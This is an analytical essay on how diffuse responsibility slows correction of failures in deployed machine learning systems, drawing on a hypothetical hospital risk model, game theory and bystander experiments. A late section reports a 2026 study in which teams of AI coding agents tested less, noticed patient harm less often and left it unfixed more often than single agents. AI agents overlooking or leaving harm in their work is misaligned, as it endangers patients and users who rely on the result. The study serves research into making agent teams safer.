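# How diffuse responsibility slows error correction in deployed machine learning systems

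## The path from failure report to correction, and who is responsible along it

Machine learning systems, such as those hospitals use to rank patients by risk and police forces use to match faces, can fail after release, sometimes in ways that testing missed. Someone then has to receive the report, find the cause, change the system and check the change. The people responsible for these steps often work for different organisations. The developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who puts it to use, may each believe that the other is responsible for the next step.

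Responsibility for a failure is diffuse when the duty to correct it is unassigned, shared, disputed, or held by someone who cannot make the correction. This should slow correction, but it is hard to show that it does, or by how much, because failures that involve many parties are often harder to correct for other reasons, and some organisations with a clear duty have little reason to hurry.

In hospitals, the developer and deployer of an AI system are usually separate. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of a national survey for ASTP, the federal health-technology office. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that supplies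 their records software, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### One failure, followed through

A hypothetical hospital buys a model that scores every patient's risk of deteriorating within a day, and a high score sends an alert to the nurses. The vendor promised that the model would catch 80% of patients who deteriorate. Over a year, 1,000 patients deteriorate and the model catches 800, as promised. But 100 of the 1,000 came from rural clinics, and their earlier blood tests are stored in another records system. The software fills in a normal value for each missing test, so these patients look healthier than they are. The model catches 40 of these 100 patients and 760 of the other 900.

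Detection could begin with the nurses who see a patient get worse without an alert, but each nurse sees few such patients. One of the 21 specialists whom Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described how several nurses might each notice a miss, months apart, and take it for a one-off. Patients and their families often spot other kinds of medical harm early, but they rarely know that a model played any part in their care (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). The hospital's analysts or the vendor could compare catch rates between groups of patients, but each may assume that the other does. Another specialist in the Owens study recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

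If a nurse files a safety report, that is the failure report, meaning the first notice to any responsible organisation. Time to correction is measured from that report and excludes the months before it. A hospital where people seldom report problems can therefore appear to correct them quickly, because its slowest stage is not measured.

The safety office now has to triage the report, deciding how serious it is and whether to send it to the ward, the IT department or the vendor. If the office chooses the wrong team, the report has to be reassigned to another. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has tried to remove this guesswork. Its ordinary safety form includes a flag for AI involvement, and every AI tool has a named clinical owner and a named model owner, who join the review of any flagged event. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke's AI governance programme, describe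 this arrangement but give no times for it, so their account doesn't show whether it is faster. They add that clear accountability for each tool is often lacking in practice.

The hospital and the vendor have to diagnose the failure together, because the hospital knows where its blood tests come from and the vendor knows what the software does when one is missing. A lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who advises hospitals notes that developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure. So the hospital waits for logs while the vendor waits for patient records, which the hospital's lawyers may want to review first.

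The hospital can mitigate the harm alone by having nurses check the rural patients by hand, lowering the alert threshold for them, or switching the model off. These steps don't remove the cause, but they work within hours if somebody has the authority to order them. The clinical owner may still wait for the governance committee, and the committee may want the vendor's diagnosis before it acts. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide before launch how they would pause a tool and what would replace it in the meantime.

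The next step is to fix the cause of the failure. The vendor could change how its software handles missing tests, or the hospital could connect the rural clinics' records. Either fix would work, but whichever organisation makes it has to pay for it. Published guidance does not fully settle who should act. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 framework for heart-disease models, leaves updates to the vendor and keeps responsibility for local authorisation and oversight with the hospital, so the hospital is responsible for a model it cannot change.

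A change counts as a correction only once someone has shown that it works, and this takes time no matter who is responsible. About eight rural patients deteriorate each month. The old version would catch about three of them and a sound one six or seven, but with so few patients, a version no better than the old one could look successful in a lucky month. Testing the new version on last year's records would be much quicker, but would require the vendor to share the software or the hospital to share the records.

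The last step is to notify the people who were harmed. The hospital knows who the 60 missed patients were, but only the vendor knows which other hospitals run the same model. Those hospitals may have no failure report of their own, so they may not know to act until the vendor tells them.

### Four forms of diffuse responsibility

From here on, "owner" means a person, team or organisation with both the duty and the power to correct a given failure. Responsibility becomes diffuse when either the duty or the power is missing, or when nobody can say who has them.

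In the invented hospital, no job description includes comparing catch rates between groups of patients, so nobody is assigned to do it and failures go unaddressed. Owens and colleagues call the general condition a responsibility vacuum. One computer scientist told them that monitoring a deployed model was not a machine learning researcher's job. The scientist suggested the hospital's IT team, then decided that the team was too overwhelmed and concluded that no existing role was a natural fit.

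Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports from the ASTP survey that nearly three-quarters of hospitals held several entities accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four or more. This is weak evidence that responsibility is diffuse, partly because the question was about evaluation, not correction. Also, a hospital where four committees have separate, well-understood tasks would give the same answer as one where each committee leaves the work to the others.

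A dispute arises when the vendor says the hospital's data are incomplete and the hospital says the software should cope with incomplete data. The dispute can last a long time because both are right.

The remaining form is the easiest to overlook because someone is named as responsible. According to Joyce and colleagues, some hospitals appoint a member of the IT staff as internal "technology owner" of a tool that a vendor built. That person can call the vendor and press for an answer but cannot change the model. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The IT employee's duty to correct the model is not achievable, however clearly the hospital has written it down.

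Correction can also be slow because an owner who could act would rather not. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals may gain from not knowing how their models perform, since institutions are not always liable for harm they never knew about. They treat this strategic ignorance as one source of the responsibility vacuum. An explanation of delay needs to separate the two, because naming an owner does not change that owner's incentives.

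### Many hands, blame and "bugs"

Political theorists call the difficulty of finding a responsible person in a large organisation the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2014) later observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that people who knew about a defect in an organisation may have lacked the power to fix it, while people with the power may not have known. In the invented case, the nurses knew about the defect but could not fix it, and the vendor, who could have fixed it, did not know.

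Thompson's problem is mainly about blame for the past, whereas the duty to correct concerns what happens next, and someone can have that duty without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a case where this difference mattered, that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person. But poor follow-up of accident reports was one of the contributing causes, and an organisation can assign someone to follow up reports without first deciding who was at fault. People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator is blamed for a system that he or she barely controlled.

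Investigations should still ask who was at fault. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals, because its readers could not then tell which offices needed redesigning. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) proposes investigating what individuals did and then appointing specific overseers who must monitor the organisation and change it, or recommend changes. Thompson concedes that this involves more people, though their duties are more precisely defined. If that is right, the number of people involved is a poor measure of how diffuse responsibility is, and a study should ask how clearly they have divided the work.

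In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating "bugs" as inevitable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products without accepting liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has strengthened these barriers. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, others deploy and monitor it, and many teams start from a model that a different company trained for general use. An error can enter at any of these stages and grow at later ones.

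Their argument about "bugs" is more relevant to delay. Every statistical model makes some mistakes, so a developer can describe a given mistake as expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it performs that well in use, its developers can call each misclassification expected. If it performs much worse, they can blame a bug rather than negligence or poor generalisation. Either way, it becomes unclear whether anyone did anything wrong. In the hospital case, the vendor promised to catch 80% and did. It could count the 60 missed rural patients among the 200 misses that everyone had accepted in advance, and close the report at triage as needing no correction.

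Sometimes that answer is honest, and Cooper and colleagues accept that certain errors are more plausibly inherent in machine learning than in older software. But the answer can be checked. If misses were random, a group of 100 patients would have about 20 of them, and very rarely more than 30, so 60 misses would need an explanation. In the hypothetical hospital, nobody is responsible for doing this calculation.

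### What would count as evidence

Interviews such as those of Owens and colleagues show how a failure might go uncorrected, but they cannot show that unclear ownership caused a delay of any particular length, because they include no measured intervals and no comparison group. A study of that effect would need to measure the time from failure report to correction (or mitigation), compare failures with and without clear ownership, and address two statistical problems.

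One is confounding by difficulty. Hard failures involve more parties and take longer to correct, whoever owns them. Suppose that an easy failure takes 10 days and a hard one 60, and that ownership makes no difference at all:

| | Easy failures (10 days each) | Hard failures (60 days each) | Average time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | 80 | 20 | 20 days |
| Shared ownership | 20 | 80 | 50 days |

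In the invented example, shared ownership does not slow correction, although it appears to add 30 days. Comparing failures of similar difficulty would reveal this, provided that someone rated the difficulty before knowing how long the correction took. Following one organisation before and after it changes who owns what, or assigning ownership at random, would be better still. The same problem arises with real data. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals which tested their models locally had more often built them in-house. Ownership may not be the reason they tested, because hospitals with higher profit margins also tested more, and money may explain both the testing and the in-house development.

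The other problem is censoring, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. A failure that nobody has corrected has no time to correction, so it drops out of the average. Suppose a study follows ten failures with clear owners and ten with shared ownership for 180 days. The clear owners correct all ten, after 40 days each. Under shared ownership, four are corrected after 30 days each and six are still open when the study ends. Averaging only the corrected failures gives 40 days for clear ownership and 30 for shared, so the worse arrangement looks better. Counting each open failure as lasting at least 180 days raises the shared average to at least 120. A researcher could also compare how many failures remain open on day 90, when all the clearly owned ones have been corrected and six of the shared ones have not. Methods for handling unfinished cases are standard in medical research,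 where some patients are still alive when a trial closes, but they require a record of every open report, so a hospital that keeps only its closed reports can't use them.

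## Why shared responsibility should delay a fix: models and arguments

In the invented hospital example, either the vendor or the hospital could correct the model. Both would benefit from the correction, but only the one that made it would pay for it. Game theorists have studied situations like this since the 1980s. Their models show why sensible parties might leave a known failure uncorrected, and they give rough estimates of the delay.

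### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer's effort benefits a whole group, and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders to emergencies. Suppose N parties could each correct a failure. Whoever corrects it loses c. If nobody acts, every party loses b, which is more than c. They all choose once, at the same time, without talking to each other.

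A party on its own will act because c is less than b. With two or more parties, each would prefer to hold back if another is going to act. The game has N equilibria (patterns of choice in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice) where exactly one party acts and the others rely on it. Any of these would be fine, but identical parties who can't communicate have no way to settle which of them should act.

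The equilibrium that treats everybody alike has each party holding back with the same probability, q. This is stable only if acting and holding back cost the same on average. Acting costs c for certain. Holding back costs b, but only when the other N − 1 parties all hold back too. So c = b × q^(N−1), and therefore:

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

chance that nobody acts = q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the correction costs a fifth of the loss it prevents (c/b = 0.2), a single party always acts. With two parties, each holds back 20% of the time, so nobody acts 4% of the time. With five, each holds back 67% of the time, and nobody acts about 13% of the time.

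Real people hold back less than the game predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), Diekmann gave students in Mannheim the choice with c/b set at 0.5. In pairs 39% held back, against a predicted 50%, and in groups of five 72% did, against 84%. If the students' choices were independent, nobody would act in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, a much smaller rise than the predicted 25% to 42%. A short review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments more widely support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but usually fail to show that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. The game therefore predicts each party's reluctance better than it predicts whether a report gets an answer.

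### Waiting for someone else to act

A failure in a deployed system stays open until someone fixes it, so a party that does nothing today can still act tomorrow. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) pointed out that when parties can see whether anyone has acted yet, they are deciding how long to wait. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) had already studied a waiting game in which each party knows its own cost of acting but not the others'. Parties with higher costs wait longer, so the party with the lowest cost acts, after a delay.

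The size of the delay is easiest to see when the parties are identical. Let each of them lose d for every day that the failure stays open, until one of them pays c to correct it. A party that waits one more day loses d, and it saves c if another party happens to act that day. It is indifferent between waiting and acting when these balance, which happens when the other N − 1 parties together act at a rate of d/c per day. Each party must then act at a rate of d/(c(N−1)), and all N together at N times that. The average wait is one divided by the combined rate:

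expected delay = (c/d) × (N−1)/N

The same result follows from the more general formula of Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, which allows the parties to differ. With c = 10 and d = 1, it gives:

| Parties who could act | Expected delay | Total cost to all parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 days | 10 |
| 2 | 5 days | 20 |
| 3 | 6.7 days | 30 |
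| 5 | 8 days | 50 |

The delay grows most between one party and two. A hospital that cut five possible owners to two would save three days, and cutting two to one would save another five. Nobody benefits from the waiting, since each party expects to lose 10 however many others there are, the same as it would lose by acting at once. Shapira and Eshel (2000), in *On the Volunteer Dilemma I*, proved a similar result for animals facing a shared danger: as the group grows, each member becomes less willing to take the risk, by just enough to leave its own chance of survival unchanged.

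The delay also depends on the ratio of c to d. If the harm to each party doubled to 2 a day, two parties would wait 2.5 days instead of 5. Failures are therefore likely to stay open longest when they are hard to correct and do little harm to each party that could correct them.

*Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) argues that nobody should wait at all if the parties differ and the situation has an end date, which is a serious objection to the arguments above. Each party has a last day on which making the correction would still be worth the effort. Once everyone else's last day has passed, the party with the latest one knows that no help is coming, so it acts. The others can foresee this, so they wait. The party with the latest day can foresee that they will wait, so it gains nothing by delaying and acts immediately. By this argument, the party with the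 most to gain relative to its effort (other things being equal) becomes the owner without being appointed.

The argument requires every party to know the others' costs and benefits and to reason backwards from a distant date. *Volunteering a Public Service* tested it experimentally and found that subjects did not treat its solution as the obvious way to play. The vendor and the hospital would find that solution harder to reach than most laboratory subjects would, since neither knows what the correction would cost the other.

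People do often settle on an obvious candidate, though. In the 1993 experiment, Diekmann gave some students a cost of 10 and told them that their partner's was 50. Only 5% of these students held back. With a smaller advantage, 40 against 50, the share of lower-cost students who held back rose to 33% in pairs and 70% in groups of five. Naming an owner can be seen as a way to create an obvious candidate when the costs alone don't.

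Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, shows that the party whom others believe to care most comes under pressure to act first, because the others then wait longer. A hospital known for taking safety seriously might therefore end up working around a vendor's faults. Shi (2022), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma with Procrastinators*, finds that the delay gets worse when the parties tend to put things off. But *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) proves that parties who meet repeatedly, and care enough about the future, can keep up an efficient pattern of volunteering, because each knows that a single default would end the cooperation.

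### Looking for the right team

Delay can also arise when everyone is willing to help. Suppose that only one team can correct the failure, that the person doing triage doesn't know which, and that every assignment has the same probability p of being right. With probability 1 − p the report makes a wrong stop and the search starts again, so the expected number of wrong stops, W, satisfies W = (1−p)(1+W). This gives:

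expected wrong stops = (1−p)/p

Suppose a report has probability p of reaching the right team each time it is sent, and each wrong team takes two days to look at it and pass it on. At p = 0.9, a report makes about 0.1 wrong stops on average, which adds about five hours. At p = 0.5 it makes one, which adds two days, and at p = 0.2 it makes four, which adds eight days. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore saves six days, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 saves less than two.

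Routing accuracy varies in practice. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7% of the incidents detected by automatic monitors went to the right team first time, but a large cloud provider may have hundreds or thousands of teams, according to *DeepTriage* (2020). The formula can also overestimate the number of wrong stops, because it assumes that nobody learns from them. If five teams are equally likely to be the right one and the report never returns to a team that has ruled itself out, the average falls from four wrong stops to two. This requires the report to include a record of its earlier stops.

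### Why a sole owner may still not act

The waiting game gives a delay of zero when only one party is responsible, provided that party bears enough of the harm. Bilodeau and Slivinski exclude from their model any party whose cost of acting exceeds the value of all its future benefits, because such a party would never act. Suppose only a vendor can correct a deployed model, the correction costs it 10, and the failure costs it 0.001 a day in complaints. Because patients bear nearly all of the harm, the vendor would lose less than 2 over a five-year contract, so it does nothing even though it has no one to wait for.

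*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic analysis of AI supply chains, assumes that one company supplies a general-purpose model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier has no liability for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so the businesses bear the safety costs. The supplier still has some reason to invest in safety, because it negotiates an access fee with each business after making the investment. If a failure turns up after a business has signed, however, the supplier may gain little from correcting it until the contract comes up for renewal.

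In one experiment, some people refused to help even when nobody else could, and about twice as many refused when helping cost more. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave $10 to every member of a group except one, and asked whether anyone would give up a small sum so that the unlucky member got nearly as much. When only one person could help, 17% to 21% refused at a cost of $1, and 40% to 42% refused at $4. Nobody had assigned these people a duty, so they weren't owners in the sense used here, and an employee with a job description would presumably refuse less often.

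### Blame for someone who cannot fix the system

More pressure should raise d and shorten the delay, but only if it reaches a party with the power to act. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which it did not reach such a party. The human operator absorbed the blame, which protected the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

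One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news coverage blamed the control-room operators, who had shut off pumps that they should have left running. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators lacked the information and authority to fix the problem. The accident began with a clogged pipe that had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

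Elish writes about how the public assigns blame and does not measure how long corrections take, so the link to delay is an inference, though a plausible one. In the hypothetical hospital, a manager might conclude that a nurse should have noticed a deteriorating patient without an alert, retrain the nurse, and close the report. The software would stay the same, and the vendor might never hear of the failure. In the waiting game, this blame would raise d for the nurse, who cannot correct the software, and leave it low for the vendor, which can.

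Elish adds that not every accident follows this pattern. The overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the press blamed the computer.

### What sharing can add

Sharing responsibility can also help, because a sole owner can be ill, overworked or mistaken about what the system is doing. In Kambe's model, when some parties may be unable to act and can't prove it, adding a party raises the chance that somebody volunteers at the very start. Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who wants to be the one to help, whether or not others would. Bergstrom and colleagues classed between 15% and 36% of their subjects this way. At 15%, a random group of five would include at least one such person 56% of the time.

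The clearest benefit of sharing responsibility is better detection. If one analyst has a 30% chance of spotting a failure in a given month, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three analysts working independently will spot it. The gain would disappear if each analyst relied on the other two and let their own chance drop to 11%. It would also shrink if all three looked at the same faulty data. Three Mile Island had at least two of every safety system, and Elish recounts how they failed together.

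Overlapping duties therefore make more sense for noticing failures than for correcting them. Time to correction starts at the failure report, so a study that measures only that interval will capture the drawbacks of shared responsibility but miss its benefit in noticing failures.

### Telling the explanations apart

A report can stay open just as long whether people are waiting for others to act, it was sent to the wrong people, or its owner has no incentive to fix the problem. These causes should leave different evidence, and they need different remedies.

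| Explanation | Likely trace in the record | What should shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for others | Several able parties know of the failure and none starts work | Naming one of them as owner, or making the correction cheaper |
| Misrouting | Repeated reassignment, then prompt work once the right team has the report | A better directory of who owns what |
| Owner without an incentive | The report reaches the right party early and stays there | Penalties, publicity or the loss of customers |

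A team that could correct a failure but would rather not may send the report elsewhere, which will look like misrouting in the record. One warning sign is a report that returns to a team that had passed it on.

The waiting game also makes a prediction that could help separate the effect of shared ownership from that of difficulty. Because the delay is proportional to c, shared ownership should add more days when the correction takes more work, and fewer when the failure hurts each party badly. If difficulty alone explained the slow corrections, equally difficult failures would take equally long to correct under sole and shared ownership. Misrouting should also add delay, but the amount would depend on how hard it is to identify the right team, and a failure with an obvious source can still take a lot of work to correct.

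## Experiments on shared responsibility in people and in AI agents

An experiment can vary only the number of people who could deal with a problem and keep its difficulty the same, so that difficulty doesn't confound the results. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, and researchers have recently run similar ones on teams of AI agents.

### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students in New York discuss personal problems over an intercom, each sitting alone in a room. The other voices were recordings. One was of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not hear whether anyone else was responding. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell an assistant in the corridor.

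| Other witnesses the student believed were listening | Number of students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The voice cut out after about two minutes, and the experiment stopped after six. By then, every student who thought they were the only witness had reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought there were four other witnesses. The cutoff therefore left the most response times unknown in the largest group. Darley and Latané ran their main analysis on speeds (one divided by the time) so that the arbitrary six-minute limit would affect the results less.

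However, the victim needs only one person to act. If each of n witnesses reports with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the shares in the table, that chance is 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. But Darley and Latané calculate that 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50% chance of having received help with one witness and no chance with five. In this experiment, sharing responsibility delayed help more than it prevented it, although samples of 13 are too small to give precise figures.

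Many of the students who didn't report had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that they were still deciding what to do. In the waiting game, by contrast, each party holds back because someone else may take on the burden of acting. Students who believed there were other witnesses also said that this hadn't affected what they did. Engineers who say in interviews that shared ownership doesn't slow them down could be mistaken in the same way.

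### Danger, familiarity and crowds

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from five decades of research, covering more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, a perpetrator was present, or the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly.

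Fischer had found a large difference of this kind in an earlier experiment, described in the British magazine The Psychologist. When a small, thin man became violent towards a woman, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When the man was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

A failing machine learning model seldom looks like an emergency. When a patient in the hypothetical hospital deteriorates without an alert, the nurses might be seeing one of the misses that everyone accepted in advance. If Fischer and colleagues are right, shared responsibility should delay the response to a statistical failure like this more than the response to a visible accident. Colleagues on one team may also hesitate less than strangers, but the hospital's staff and the vendor's engineers may never have met.

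Victims in real emergencies can also be more likely to get help than the laboratory results suggest. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.10, so if a victim's chance of help were 91%, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 96%.

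These results are compatible with the bystander effect. An average conflict had 16 bystanders, fewer than four of whom intervened, so most people did nothing even though someone usually helped. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less willing to act in a larger crowd, and because their study was observational, it can't show that the crowd caused the extra help.

Street conflicts also differ from software failures in ways that make help more likely. Bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in, and several can help at once. A hospital, like the students on the intercom, usually can't see whether the other party, here the vendor, has started to act, and two teams that change the same system without coordinating may make it worse.

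### Requests sent to several people

Failure reports are often sent to several people at once, and psychologists have tested how this affects replies. Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam posed as a student and e-mailed 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university, to ask whether it had a biology faculty. Of the people who received the message alone, 64% replied, compared with 50% of those who could see that it had also gone to four other addresses (The Tribune, 2002). People e-mailed alone also gave more helpful replies.

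Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, varied the number of recipients more widely. They asked 400 graduate students for the web address of the university library, in a message that appeared to go to 1, 2, 15 or 50 people. The other names were invented, so the last column below is calculated on the assumption that people decide independently.

| Apparent recipients | Share who replied | Chance of at least one reply from a real group of that size |
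|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 33% | 55% |
| 15 | 14% | 90% |
| 50 | 14% | Over 99% |

Writing to more people is a good strategy for someone who needs a web address, because one reply is enough and takes a minute to write. But correcting a model can take weeks, so an error report sent to 15 people might bring two helpful replies, neither from someone who intends to correct the model.

The results also fit the waiting game poorly. In that model, adding a second party causes the largest increase in delay, but Blair and colleagues found no significant difference between one recipient and two. They suggest that people in pairs may have doubted that the other person got the message, while people who saw only their own name may have suspected a mass mailing. The researchers did not time the replies, because they could not reliably tell when someone had opened the message.

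Markey (2000) measured how long help took to arrive. Over 30 days, a researcher visited 400 chat rooms and asked how to look up another user's profile. Help took longer in rooms with more people, but room size made almost no difference when the request named one person. Markey did not assign the rooms at random, so busy rooms may have been slower for other reasons. Still, of these studies, this one most closely matches the claim that naming an owner shortens delay. Fatkin later found that requests on social media also drew more responses when they included a personal greeting, but questioned whether diffusion of responsibility applies online at all.

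The effect seems to depend on whether the others could do the job. Blair and colleagues cite experiments by Bickman in which bystanders who couldn't help did not make anyone else less willing to act. If that holds in organisations, copying a report to ten managers who can't change the model should do little harm, provided that the one engineer who can change it knows the managers can't. In Darley and Latané's experiment, however, all five students who believed that the other witness had worked in a hospital emergency ward still reported the seizure, though five people are too few to show that a better-qualified witness makes no difference.

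### Teams of AI agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, made a similar comparison with AI agents, which are language models that can run code, edit files and send messages by themselves. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine running the same model, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times on each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, had already reported that teams can behave less safely than their members do alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause and for remedies.

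One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

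The other programming job was a news recommender that picks 50 articles from 90, half of which are misinformation. It was supposed to recommend almost no misinformation and attract five million views. These goals conflicted too, because most of the popular articles were misinformation.

In the ordinary team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts, one for each coding agent. The coders could not message one another, and none had an explicit duty to check that the finished program was safe. On the sepsis job, teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the other two models. On the recommender job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A more capable model did not consistently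 make teams safer or less safe relative to a single agent.

To see whether diffuse responsibility explained the gap, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was harming patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether any agent said that someone else should fix the harm or that it didn't need fixing. It had to support every positive entry with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, even though any one of a team's nine agents could have taken these steps, teams tested less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they did discover.

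Across all five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Adjusting for testing and discovery reduced the gap to 17 points, and also adjusting for attempts at a fix reduced it to 4. Statistically, these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Much of that comes from what agents did after they had seen the harm, which is the stage measured by time to correction.

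Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the 84% is not a causal estimate, because they randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements despite the rule about quotations. On the recommender job, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and that share is not statistically significant. Ordinary teams discovered harm in 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so they had fewer chances to ignore it.

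The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety over the ordinary team. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases caught, and for the recommender it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis (percentage points) | Recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
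| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file, which made it an owner in the sense used here. Adding the lead closed the average gap on the sepsis job, but the small gain on the recommender could easily be due to chance. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in writing their own parts. The lead and the document together were the most reliable arrangement, and on the sepsis job they raised safety even in the worst tenth of runs.

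On the sepsis job, group chat raised the share of cases caught by 54 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.7, but lowered it slightly for Opus 4.6. Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap on either job, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

Two other ways of assigning responsibility also failed to close the gap on the sepsis job. In one, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and had instructions to fix any problem, wherever it came from. All eight coders had the duty and the power to fix problems, so each could still leave the work to the others. In the other, coders had to refer safety concerns to the manager. The manager could read the team's files but had no tools for editing them, so it could only ask for corrections, like the hospital's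 "technology owner" of a vendor's model.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals for clients ranging from a car plant with a waste problem to a company trying to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well raised it further. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models.

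These results support naming an owner, but they don't show that agents hesitate for the same reasons as people. The agents are trained to follow instructions closely, so a coding agent that ignores a fault outside its own part may be doing what it was told. The safety scores also partly reflect a choice between conflicting goals, because a team that catches more sepsis cases usually spends more. The study treats the single agent's balance between detection and spending as the right one.

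### From one task to a whole organisation

Darley and Latané waited up to six minutes for a response, Blair and colleagues counted replies for two weeks, and the AI agents stopped after finishing one job. None of these experiments followed a failure through diagnosis, negotiation with a vendor, repair and testing. They are most informative about decisions to act, such as answering a report or agreeing to take it on.

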